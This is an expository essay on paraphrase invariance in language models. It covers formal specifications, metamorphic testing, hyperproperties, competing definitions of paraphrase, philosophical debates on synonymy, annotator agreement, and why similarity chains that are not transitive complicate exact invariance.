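# Paraphrase invariance for language models when "same meaning" has no formal definition

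## What does it mean to require that rewording not change a model's answer?

A language model is a program that takes text and produces text in reply, often an answer to a question. Different people ask it the same question in different words. Paraphrase invariance is the requirement that the model's answer stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

Suppose three users ask a model "Which network did Homeland premiere on?", "Which network originally aired Homeland?" and "What network first broadcast Homeland?", and it answers Showtime to the first two and HBO to the third. Showtime is right, but even a reader who has never heard of the programme can tell from the conflicting answers that something has gone wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) used a similar example, testing whether models completed "Homeland premiered on" and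 "Homeland originally aired on" with the same word.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, accept that a model's output may vary when it summarises or writes fiction, but hold that in high-stakes work "meaning-preserving rephrasings should yield meaning-preserving outputs". They argue that a model that gives conflicting answers to one question may be relying on surface patterns rather than content. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues from formal semantics, which ties the meaning of a sentence to its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. On this argument, a rational system should treat two expressions with the same truth conditions alike. This fits statements better than it fits prompts. "Grade this essay" is neither true nor false, so the argument doesn't cover it until someone specifies what takes the place of truth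 conditions for an instruction.

### The template

Write f for the model and f(x) for its answer to the input x. The requirement then has this form:

For all inputs x and x′: if R(x, x′), then S(f(x), f(x′)).

Paraphrase invariance can be written as an implication between an input relation R and an output relation S. If R(x, x′) holds, meaning "x′ is a paraphrase of x", then S must hold between the model's outputs, meaning "these are the same answer". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) uses this form with paraphrase as its example. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a score that is 0 when the implication holds and −1 when it fails. Other choices of R and S produce other requirements, for instance that a model give contradictory verdicts on contradictory statements.

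The implication applies only to inputs that R connects. It doesn't require the answers to be correct, so a model that replies "Showtime" to every question satisfies it. Pres and colleagues guard against such trivial solutions by combining the consistency score with an ordinary training objective that rewards good answers one at a time.

### What f stands for

Questions to a model usually come with instructions, such as "reply with the name of one network", and changing these instructions can also change the answer. Cho and colleagues therefore treat the input as a pair, the text and the instructions, and vary only the text.

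A model's answer can also change by chance, even when the wording stays the same. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a separate procedure picks a token. A setting called temperature affects how often that procedure picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which researchers call deterministic decoding, and f is then a mathematical function, with one output for each input. Faghih and colleagues test models this way so that they can attribute a changed answer to the wording rather than to chance.

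In practice f is only nearly a function. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. Someone who tests a model through a company's interface cannot fix the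 order, and may not be able to set the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users change it.

A model's answer can change even when the prompt is repeated exactly, so changes under paraphrase should be compared with changes under exact repetition. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers, or 97.2%. Across ten models, consistency under paraphrase ranged from 67% to 93%. The gap suggests that rewording causes most of the changes, though the paraphrase figures come from only 15 items and the repeat figure from a single model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in older models at temperature 0. For gpt-4o-mini, the share of distinct outputs was about 24% on exact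 repeats and 57% on altered inputs. However, those figures count any difference in the text, so some of the "distinct" outputs may well be the same answer in other words.

If the model samples, f(x) is a distribution over answers, and it makes more sense for S to compare the distributions under the two wordings than to compare single answers. Suppose one wording yields Showtime with probability 0.9 and HBO with probability 0.1, while another yields them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. One draw from each will disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. But two draws from the first wording already disagree with probability 0.18, and two from the second with probability 0.48, for an average of 0.33. The rewording accounts only for the excess, 0.09, which is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. Deterministic decoding would not reveal this shift, since Showtime is the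 more probable answer under both wordings.

### A requirement on pairs of runs

Detecting a violation of the template requires comparing at least two answers. A model that says HBO has made a factual error, but that answer alone doesn't show whether the model is invariant. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides terms for this kind of requirement. It describes a system by the set of its possible executions and records each execution as a trace, a sequence of states. A trace property is a condition that can be checked on each trace separately, such as "never write to the network after reading from a file". A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces.

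For some hyperproperties, a finite observation can expose a violation, and nothing the system does later can repair it. Clarkson and Schneider use the term k-safety when k traces are always enough to expose a violation. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference between 1-safety and 2-safety with a bank's credit-screening model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is a 1-safety property, because one decision can expose a violation. The rule that an applicant who has been denied a loan must not be approved after their income falls is a 2-safety property, because exposing a violation takes two decisions.

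Paraphrase invariance for a deterministic model is also a 2-safety property. The most similar property in Clarkson and Schneider's paper is a security requirement called observational determinism. It requires any two runs that initially look alike to a user without clearance to keep looking alike to that user. Replacing "look alike" with "mean the same" gives roughly paraphrase invariance. But the security version has an advantage because the system's designers label each piece of data as public or secret, and those labels determine what a user without clearance can see.

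A 2-safety property covers every pair that R connects, so one bad pair refutes it however well the model does elsewhere, and no number of good pairs is enough to establish it. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) makes a corresponding distinction for neural networks in general between local robustness, which concerns small changes around one given input, and global robustness, which concerns all pairs of inputs. A test that rewrites benchmark questions is local in this sense. To prove a 2-safety property, a verifier can treat two runs of a model as one run of a larger system, because Clarkson and Schneider show that a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it running side by side.

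All this assumes that f is deterministic. If the model samples and S compares distributions, two differing answers don't refute invariance, since chance could have produced them. Similarly, in Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on mean response time over all executions, a few slow runs cannot refute the limit, because enough quick ones would bring the mean back down. Invariance is still a hyperproperty for a sampling model, but a tester can only gather statistical evidence against it.

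### Finding a fault without the right answer

Software testers often can't tell whether an output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily check the result. But if the connections run both ways, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug. This rule is an example of a metamorphic relation, which links a relation between inputs to a relation between the corresponding outputs. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) contrast metamorphic relations with program invariants, which must hold within each run.

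The template above is a metamorphic relation, and Cho and colleagues used it to catch an error in GPT-4. The task was to say whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The cat is asleep on the sofa" entails "The cat is asleep", but not the other way round. GPT-4 first classed a pair of texts as neutral, meaning that neither entailment nor contradiction holds, but switched to entailment after the input was paraphrased. If the paraphrase was sound, at least one of those verdicts had to be wrong, though the test couldn't show which. The second was wrong, because the first text gave no evidence that the man it described was performing; he could have been playing at home. Matching verdicts would have proved much less, since both could have been wrong.

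### An exact input relation and an inexact one

A program that squares numbers must give the same output for x and −x. Anyone can see whether two inputs differ only in sign, and algebra guarantees that such inputs have equal squares. If the program returns 49 for 7 and 48 for −7, it is indisputably faulty.

Nobody has a procedure for deciding whether x′ is a paraphrase of x. No theorem guarantees that paraphrases have the same correct answer, and competent speakers disagree about whether some pairs of texts are paraphrases. So when a model answers x and x′ differently, either the model is unstable or the two texts don't mean the same thing.

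Formal statements of the requirement tend to represent sameness of meaning with a symbol, without giving a procedure for testing it. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) writes SemanticallyEquivalent(P, P′) = True for two prompts. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) writes sem(p) = sem(τ(p)), where τ rewrites the problem p. An experiment has to replace the symbol with something computable. Faghih and colleagues accept a rewording only if a language model judges that it asks for exactly the same information and an entailment classifier finds that each wording follows from the other. Strictly, their results apply to rewordings that pass both checks, and how far they extend to rewordings with the same meaning depends on how good the checks are.

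The notation can also bring in mathematical assumptions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes [x] for the class of all questions equivalent to x and requires a model's confidence to depend only on the class. Such classes exist if sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if a is related to b, then b is related to a) and transitive (if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c). "Has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation, and it sorts people into at most 366 groups. "Has a birthday within a week of" is only a tolerance relation, which is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. Birthdays on 1 May and 6 May fall within a week of each other, and so do 6 May and 11 May, but 1 May and 11 May do not. This relation doesn't sort people into natural groups,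 because any boundary would separate some people whose birthdays are within a week of each other. If sameness of meaning is also only a tolerance relation, questions may not sort into classes either, and exact invariance becomes a quite different requirement.

Two-way logical entailment is an equivalence relation because entailments chain together, but a classifier's estimates of entailment may not. Embeddings generally give a tolerance relation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained program assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and closeness is commonly measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide. If the embeddings of three questions point at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, neighbouring questions have a similarity of about 0.97 and the outer two have about 0.87.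 *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) took a similarity above 0.95 as confirmation that two clinical questions were paraphrases. By that rule, the middle question would be a paraphrase of both outer questions, but they would not be paraphrases of each other.

### Where meaning enters

Someone has to make three judgements about meaning to evaluate a model with the template. The most obvious is the choice of pairs, since R determines which texts the test compares.

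Comparing answers also requires judgement. Faghih and colleagues can treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer by a rule of arithmetic, but no such rule exists for the Feynman texts. Queens is part of New York City, so "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are compatible, but the first is more specific. If S means "the same string of characters", nearly every long reply will count as a violation, while a looser S will mean missing some real contradictions.

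Requiring invariance also means deciding that a difference between answers is a fault. A patient who writes "heart attack" and a doctor who writes "myocardial infarction" may be asking about the same condition, but a good reply to one may not suit the other.

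## Is there one relation of "same meaning"?

To choose pairs of texts for the template, a tester needs some idea of what makes one text a paraphrase of another. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and different pairs qualify under each. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) uses the example "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each". Few readers will notice a difference if "accommodate" replaces "seat". Using "cram in" instead keeps the number of students the same but makes the speaker seem to disapprove of the buses.

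A strict definition, which requires exactly the same meaning, excludes "cram in". Bhagat and Hovy include it as a quasi-paraphrase, a text that conveys approximately the same meaning in different words, and they report that linguists mostly use "paraphrase" in this looser way. They even include "their buses might accommodate 40 students each", although "might" turns a statement of fact into a possibility. They also cite a linguist, Clark, who held that any two forms in a language contrast in meaning. If Clark is right, the strict relation connects each text only to itself, so every deterministic model trivially satisfies paraphrase invariance.

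### Operations that make a quasi-paraphrase

Bhagat and Hovy tried to give the looser notion some structure by listing 25 operations that turn a sentence into a quasi-paraphrase. They applied nearly every operation to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The table gives their examples of seven operations, with the share of test sentences that the annotators accepted.

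| Operation | Illustration | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | "Chris can run fast, too" → "Chris can, too" | 100% |
| Synonym | "Google bought YouTube" → "Google acquired YouTube" | 95% |
| Approximate number | "At least 23 U.S. soldiers" → "About 25 U.S. soldiers" | 95% |
| Active to passive | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% |
| Change of modality | "Google must buy YouTube" → "Google bought YouTube" | 80% |
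| Implication | "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" → "Google bought YouTube" | 70% |
| Device for its user | "The pilot took off" → "The plane took off" | 30% |

Under a strict definition of "same meaning", turning an active sentence into a passive one should be judged to preserve meaning more often than rounding a number. Here it was judged to do so slightly less often, though the gap was only two judgements out of twenty. Kappa for the annotators' agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

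Including some of these operations in a specification would make correct answers count as violations. Suppose a model reads either "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" or "Google bought YouTube" and must say whether the purchase has gone through. It should give different answers. If the input relation R included the implication operation, the model could satisfy the specification only by giving the same answer to both. Giving the same answer to texts whose correct answers differ is called over-invariance.

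One way to make the strict definition precise is to require the same truth conditions, so that each text entails the other, but this admits pairs that nobody would call paraphrases. For example, "7 is a prime number" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true in every possible circumstance, so each entails the other. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) note in *What's Mine becomes Yours* that researchers have nevertheless repeatedly equated paraphrase with entailment in both directions. Kovatchev (2022), by contrast, kept the relations separate in *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* and built a corpus with independent labels for paraphrase, entailment, contradiction, specificity and similarity.

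### Definitions that depend on the job

People paraphrase for different reasons, and what they are willing to change depends on the reason. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition of paraphrasing. They identified 25 tasks that count as paraphrasing and sorted them into those that require an equivalent text and those that require only a similar one. The second group includes adapting a text for readers abroad, where "The price for a pound of rice is around one dollar" becomes a sentence about half a kilo and one euro and 50 cents. It also includes suggesting search queries, where "why do we yawn so much" counts as a paraphrase of "why do we yawn".

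The groups are hard to separate. Gohsen and colleagues put text simplification among the tasks that preserve meaning exactly, and give the example of simplifying "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" to "He lived in London. He was a teacher." The simplified version leaves out that the teaching was practical and that it was his main occupation rather than his only one.

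This matters for testing because researchers often take their idea of a paraphrase from a corpus, a ready-made collection of pairs. Gohsen and colleagues trained a classifier to match each pair to one of five tasks, and ran it on four general-purpose corpora. It assigned 63% of the pairs in one corpus to sentence simplification and 77% of those in another to style transfer. These exact shares are unreliable, since the classifier labelled only 16% of the pairs in a third corpus as image captions, when all of them are. But Bhagat and Hovy had found a similar contrast when they labelled 30 sentence pairs from each of two corpora by hand. Substitutions that rely on knowledge of the world, such as "Bush" for "the government", made up 32% of the changes in one corpus and 6% in the other. The same model may therefore pass a test of whether it treats paraphrases alike on one corpus and fail it on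 another.

Another approach is to record what changed between two texts instead of judging only whether they mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues for breaking paraphrases down into types of change, such as reordering words or replacing a word with a synonym. A tester can then report that a model is stable when active sentences become passive, which is narrower and easier to check than a claim about paraphrase in general.

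However, the type of change doesn't determine whether the meaning stays the same. One type is deleting a word, and Wahle points out that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. Another is replacing a specific term with a general one. "My dog is sick" can usually replace "My chihuahua is sick", since the owner is talking about the same animal. But "She dislikes dogs" can't replace "She dislikes chihuahuas", since she may like other dogs, so somebody still has to judge each case.

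### Philosophical doubts about synonymy

Several mid-twentieth-century philosophers argued that the problem is deeper than a lack of good definitions. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Willard Van Orman Quine tried to explain synonymy without relying on an equally obscure notion. He considered a substitution test, which counts two expressions as synonymous if swapping them never turns a true sentence into a false one. Quine assumed that every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa. In a language that only describes which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" then pass the test, although they plainly differ in meaning.

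Adding the word "necessarily" to the language repairs the test, because it is necessarily true that creatures with hearts have hearts but not that they have kidneys. Quine replied that "necessarily", in the sense needed here, applies only to statements that are true by virtue of their meaning. Understanding the word therefore requires already understanding truth by virtue of meaning, which synonymy was meant to explain, so the explanation is circular.

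In *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), Nelson Goodman tried to explain sameness of meaning using only what words apply to. "Centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, but "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture" apply to different pictures. Goodman therefore proposed that two words have the same meaning only if they, and all the longer phrases built from them in parallel, apply to the same things. No two words meet this condition. For example, the phrase "a centaur that is not a unicorn" is a centaur description but not a unicorn description, so "centaur description" and "unicorn description" apply to different things, and one can write a similar phrase for any pair of words. One may object that a difference so easily produced has little to do with meaning. Goodman accepted the result and concluded that different words have only degrees of likeness in meaning, which may be enough for a given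 conversation.

Benson Mates's argument, in *Synonymity* (1950), concerns reports of what people believe. It can be put with "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". Consider this sentence:

Nobody doubts that whoever believes the strike lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted a fortnight.

That seems true. But if we replace only the last "fortnight" with "period of fourteen days", somebody may well doubt that everyone who believes the one believes the other, and a single doubter makes the new sentence false, though the original was true. Since the same substitution works with any pair of expressions, no two of them are interchangeable everywhere. Mates was arguing against a definition by Rudolf Carnap that was already stricter than sameness of truth conditions, because it required two sentences to be built in the same way from matching parts.

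Less contrived versions of this case come up in prompts to language models. Suppose a prompt says that Tom thinks a fortnight is ten days, and that he has read that the strike lasted a fortnight. Tom thinks the strike lasted a fortnight, but most readers would say he doesn't think it lasted fourteen days. A model that gave the same answer to both questions would have misunderstood the story. So even a perfect list of synonyms wouldn't give a safe rule for generating paraphrases, because the rule would fail inside reports of belief.

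Alonzo Church answered Mates in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954). German has no single word for "fortnight", so a careful translator would turn both long sentences into the same German sentence. That sentence can't be both true and false, so the two English sentences must have the same truth value. Church concluded that the supposed doubter has a doubt about English words and misdescribes it. On this view, Tom is also confused about a word rather than about the strike. That may be right as a theory of belief, but it is little help in building a test, because a user who asks what Tom thinks wants an answer that takes his confusion into account.

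H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson defended synonymy more directly in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They thought Quine had demanded too much, since few useful words have a definition that avoids all related notions. They also argued that people who have learned "means the same" from some examples apply it to new cases in much the same way as each other, which is evidence of a real distinction. They added that if it makes no sense to say that two sentences mean the same, it is hard to see how it makes sense to ask what a sentence means.

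Their defence suits an engineer fairly well. It asks for agreement among speakers and doesn't ask for a definition, and one can measure agreement.

### How far people agree

*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024), a benchmark for programs that detect paraphrases, includes 338 sentence pairs chosen to be hard. Earlier annotators had placed these pairs between 4 and 5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means complete equivalence. A researcher with a background in semantics and a student independently judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. They agreed on 83% of the pairs and disagreed on 56. Two people answering at random with the same proportions of yes and no would have agreed on about 55%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.63.

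The two annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled all but 13. Michail and colleagues labelled those 13 as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue for a difference in meaning than to prove that there is none. A tester who labelled them as paraphrases would have a slightly different R. The old similarity scores didn't settle the question either, since both annotators sometimes accepted pairs scored below 5 and sometimes rejected pairs scored exactly 5.

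Other projects report much higher agreement. Faghih and colleagues asked annotators whether pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing" and found agreement above 92% on each of four datasets. *Brittlebench* (2026) had three experts rate rewritten benchmark questions on a graded scale and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.836. This measure is similar to kappa, but it works for any number of raters and counts near misses as partial agreement.

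These figures are compatible with the lower ones, because the pairs differ. Faghih and colleagues showed their annotators rewordings that had already passed an automatic filter, so most of the doubtful ones had gone. The *Brittlebench* experts also saw some deliberately poor paraphrases, added to anchor the bottom of the scale, and obvious cases of that kind tend to raise an agreement score if the calculation includes them. Grice and Strawson's claim holds up well for the clear cases. Near the boundary, two competent readers who have agreed to apply the same label will still divide on about one pair in six, and talking it over doesn't always help. (People disagree about entailment too.)

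One such dispute concerns a pair of sentences from an older corpus. According to the first, 568 wz.1902 guns were in the Polish inventory in 1923, and according to the second, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902. The corpus labels them as different in meaning. A language model that Michail and colleagues tested classified them as paraphrases, apparently treating "wz.1902" as a type of gun. Michail and colleagues suspect the corpus label is wrong, but concede that an extremely strict reader could defend it, since the guns in the first sentence might have ended up in another inventory.

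### How the question changes the verdict

Michail and colleagues also tested different names for the relation. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, whether pairs of sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. To check whether the model missed paraphrases, they used 167 pairs from the guidelines for a formal notation that gives all sentences with the same meaning the same structure. One pair is "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and a passive version in which he wants to be believed by her.

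The model wrongly rejected 9.0% of these guaranteed pairs when asked about "paraphrases", 34.7% when asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences, and 35.3% when asked about sentences "expressing the same content". Michail and colleagues had expected the third phrase to fall between the other two in strictness. On datasets containing no paraphrases, the two stricter wordings reduced the average share of pairs that the model wrongly accepted from 9.3% to 1.2% and 1.6%.

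Part of this is a weak model making mistakes. With all three wordings, it answered no when asked whether "The disaster saddened the girl" and "The girl was saddened by the disaster" were paraphrases. Its error on the 338 hard pairs ranged from 38% to 56%, while always answering no would have given an error of only 32%. Still, the shift went in a consistent direction. The model accepted fewer pairs as "semantically equivalent" than as "paraphrases", much as linguists accept fewer under the strict definition.

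*SPARTA* (2025), which rewrites descriptions of objects in pictures to mislead programs that look for the objects, provides a partial check on later models. The researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand and compared a simple yes-or-no prompt with two detailed ones that included ten worked examples and a five-point scale. Qwen3-32B's results barely changed, and it accepted between 95% and 99% of the pairs that people had accepted. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from 64% to 71% with the detailed prompts, while the share of its acceptances that people agreed with dropped from 63% to 52% and 55%. The prompt therefore still affected which pairs a model accepted, but less than in the earlier experiment. The comparison is loose because these prompts differ in several ways at once, whereas the earlier experiment changed a single phrase. Neither experiment covers the strongest models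 of late 2026.

### The same words in another conversation

So far R has been a relation between two texts, but the texts alone often don't determine whether they mean the same thing. If one person says "That book is mine" and another replies "That book is yours", they have said the same thing, but if one person says both, they have contradicted themselves.

Wegmann and colleagues studied cases like this in news interviews, where hosts often restate what a guest has said. They define a context-dependent paraphrase as two stretches of text that are at least approximately equivalent in a given situation, but not necessarily in every reasonable one. In one interview, a guest says he is about to commentate on a papal mass from Rome for the 20th time, and the host replies that he has "been doing this for a while now". "For the 20th time" and "for a while" aren't generally synonymous, but here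 the host restates the guest's point.

Context can also remove an equivalence. One guest spoke of militant groups firing at the military, and the host asked why the army had decided to clear out the camp that day. "The military" and "the army" may be near-synonyms in isolation, but the host was asking something new, so the researchers told annotators not to count such cases.

The study collected 5,581 judgements on 600 exchanges. Annotators had to complete a 15-minute training with examples and pass attention and comprehension checks. Only 49% of those who finished the training passed. Agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 on 100 exchanges balanced between paraphrases and non-paraphrases, 0.23 on 100 random exchanges, and 0.19 on 400 chosen to contain mostly paraphrases. For the exchange "Maybe the money will help" and "It can't hurt, let's put it that way", 9 of 20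 annotators saw a paraphrase. The others could reasonably think the host doubted that the money would help.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this, since the researchers inspected 100 judgements and found 90 of them at least plausible. But the task was harder than comparing two sentences, because annotators had to decide whether any part of a long reply restated any part of a long statement. Alpha also tends to be low when one answer is rare, as it was in the random set. The study didn't ask anyone to judge the same exchanges without their context, so it doesn't show how often context changes a verdict. It does show that whether some pairs count as paraphrases depends on the conversation they appear in.

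Wahle observes that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club in question is a nightclub. Questions to a chatbot depend on context in the same way. "Which clubs are open tonight?" and "Which nightclubs are open tonight?" should usually get the same answer, but perhaps not after a conversation about golf. A specification for conversations would need a relation with a third term, R(x, x′, c), where c is the preceding context, including who is speaking.

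### The same words in another task

Whether two wordings are interchangeable depends on what they are used for. A model that labels hotel reviews as positive or negative should give "The room was great" and "The room was superb" the same label, but a model that predicts how many stars the guest gave could sensibly answer four for the first and five for the second. Similarly, "seat" and "cram in" are interchangeable for someone who wants to know how many students fit on a bus, but not for someone who wants to know what the school thinks of its buses. This is close to Goodman's suggestion that likeness of meaning need only be sufficient for the purpose at hand.

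A task can make the relation stricter in unexpected ways. *SPARTA* accepts a rewording only if it keeps the original's capital letters and final punctuation, because its dataset mixes fragments with full sentences. Under that rule, "a person is calling someone" and "A person is calling someone." are not paraphrases, although they mean the same thing.

Faghih and colleagues explicitly tie the relation to the task. They told annotators to accept two questions if people could use them interchangeably without changing the answer. Read loosely, this criterion accepts questions that differ in meaning. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "In which city does the Australian parliament meet?" have the same answer, Canberra, but a model that gets only one of them right may just be missing a fact. They also required the questions to ask exactly the same thing, which presumably rules out such pairs.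 One way to state this stricter reading is that the answers would have to match however the facts had turned out.

Tying R to the task removes part of the appeal of metamorphic testing, which was that a tester could find faults without knowing the right answers. To decide whether "great" and "superb" belong together in a test of star ratings, the tester has to know whether the two reviews deserve the same number of stars. The tester doesn't need to know how many stars each deserves, but still has to make a judgement about correct answers that can't be looked up in a dictionary of synonyms.

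## What does exact invariance imply when sameness of meaning is not transitive?

A newspaper reports that some of the delegates at a conference backed a motion. Successive editors change "some" to "several", "many", "most", "nearly all" and finally "all". A lenient reader could accept each change as a rough paraphrase, much as the annotators in Bhagat and Hovy's study accepted most approximated numbers. But the first and last versions differ in meaning. If a user pastes in the report and asks "Did every delegate back the motion?", the right answer is yes for the "all" version, and for the "some" version it is that the report doesn't say so. A model that gives the same answer for both versions in every neighbouring pair gives the same answer for all six, so it must get at least one of these two wrong.

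### How the requirement spreads along a chain

Suppose R connects x₀ to x₁, x₁ to x₂, and so on up to xₙ. Exact invariance then requires f(x₀) = f(x₁), f(x₁) = f(x₂), and so on up to f(xₙ₋₁) = f(xₙ). Equality is transitive, so f(x₀) = f(xₙ), even if R doesn't connect x₀ to xₙ directly.

Two texts are related by R\* when a chain of R-steps, each taken in either direction, joins them. A chain may have no steps, so every text is related to itself. R\* is therefore reflexive. It is also symmetric, because a chain can be followed backwards, and transitive, because two chains that meet form a longer one. This makes R\* an equivalence relation. It is the smallest one containing R, since any equivalence relation containing R must, by transitivity, contain every pair that a chain joins.

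Getting the same answer from the model is an equivalence relation between texts, so if it contains R, it must also contain R\*. A model therefore satisfies exact invariance for R if and only if it satisfies it for R\*. A tester who writes down a tolerance relation has in effect specified an equivalence relation, which may be much coarser than intended.

R\* groups texts into connected components, where two texts share a component if a chain of R-steps links them. An exactly invariant model must give the same answer to every text in a component. If such chains link all texts, the only models that satisfy the specification are those that give every text the same answer.

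If the two ends of a chain get different answers, the model's answer must change between at least one pair of neighbours. An accurate model's answer has to change somewhere along a chain from "some" to "all", so a tester who counts that change as an error is penalising accuracy.

Vague words make long chains of paraphrases easy to build, but two steps can be enough to link sentences with different meanings if a paraphrase drops information. Gohsen and colleagues give an example of simplification that turns a sentence about a man devoted chiefly to practical teaching into "He was a teacher". The same simplification would suit a sentence about a man devoted chiefly to theoretical teaching. If R accepts both simplifications, the model must give the same answer for both original sentences when a user asks what kind of teaching the man did.

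### The sorites paradox and similarity cutoffs

The delegates' case is an example of the sorites paradox. In the best-known version, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing the grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes the paradox as combining a series whose neighbours differ only slightly with a vague predicate that is true of the first item and false of the last. Following the philosopher Crispin Wright, it calls a vague term tolerant if the term continues to apply across such slight differences. In the delegates' case, the predicate is "means roughly the same as the first report".

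One common response to the sorites paradox is to deny that every small step preserves the predicate. Exact invariance rules this out because it requires the model to treat every small step as making no difference. The specification is still consistent, since a model can comply by answering questions about a report that says "all" as if it said "some".

Tolerance relations also arise in perception. Henri Poincaré, who first pointed out their mathematical importance, noted that a person may be unable to tell a 10-gram weight from an 11-gram one, or 11 grams from 12, but easily tell 10 from 12.

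Any rule that counts two texts as paraphrases when their similarity exceeds a cutoff can have this problem. If R holds when the distance d between two texts is at most ε, then two steps can cover a distance of up to 2ε, and n steps up to nε. Such a rule is transitive at every cutoff only if d(x, z) never exceeds the larger of d(x, y) and d(y, z). Distances between species on an evolutionary tree can have this property if measured by the time since the last common ancestor. Angles between embeddings don't have it in general.

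At the cosine cutoff of 0.95 mentioned earlier, each step can cover about 18 degrees, so ten steps can reach an embedding that points in the opposite direction. Whether actual texts lie along the way has to be tested, and a small test set of unrelated questions may well have gaps too wide for a single step. A stricter cutoff creates more gaps, but it also rejects more genuine paraphrases.

### Adding pairs that need different answers

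No choice of R can rule out the model that replies "Showtime" to every question, so the specification needs a second half. Let D be a set of pairs whose correct answers differ, and add this requirement:

For all inputs x and x′: if D(x, x′), then f(x) ≠ f(x′).

A constant model fails on every pair in D. But requiring equal answers on pairs in R can conflict with requiring different answers on pairs in D. If enough distinct answers are available, some model can satisfy both requirements exactly when no pair in D lies inside a single component of R. If a pair in D lies inside a component, a chain of pairs in R forces its two answers to be equal, while D requires them to differ. If no pair does, a model that gives each component a different answer satisfies both requirements.

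The need for "enough distinct answers" can be a real restriction. Suppose D contains all three pairs formed from "Nobody backed the motion", "Half the delegates backed the motion" and "Everybody backed the motion". A model that can only say yes or no must give two of these sentences the same answer, even if each is in its own component. Finding the smallest sufficient number of answers is a graph-colouring problem, in which the components are points, the pairs in D are lines between them, and joined points must have different colours. A model that replies in free text has enough distinct answers.

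Satisfying both halves still doesn't make a model correct. It could answer each component with a different nonsense word.

On a finite test set, a tester can check for conflicts by merging linked items:

1. Put each text in a group of its own.
2. For each pair in R, merge the two texts' groups.
3. For each pair in D, check whether both texts have ended up in the same group.

For example, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words, compares "Flights from New York to Florida", "Flights to Florida from NYC" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The first two are paraphrases, and the third reverses the journey. If R links the first two and D links the first and third, the procedure produces two groups and finds no conflict. If a paraphrase detector also wrongly links the second and third in R because they share so many words, all three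 texts merge into one group, and no model can pass the test. To find the wrong link, the tester can reread the links in the shortest chain between the two conflicting texts. Finding no conflict is less informative, because a larger test set might contain the missing links of a chain.

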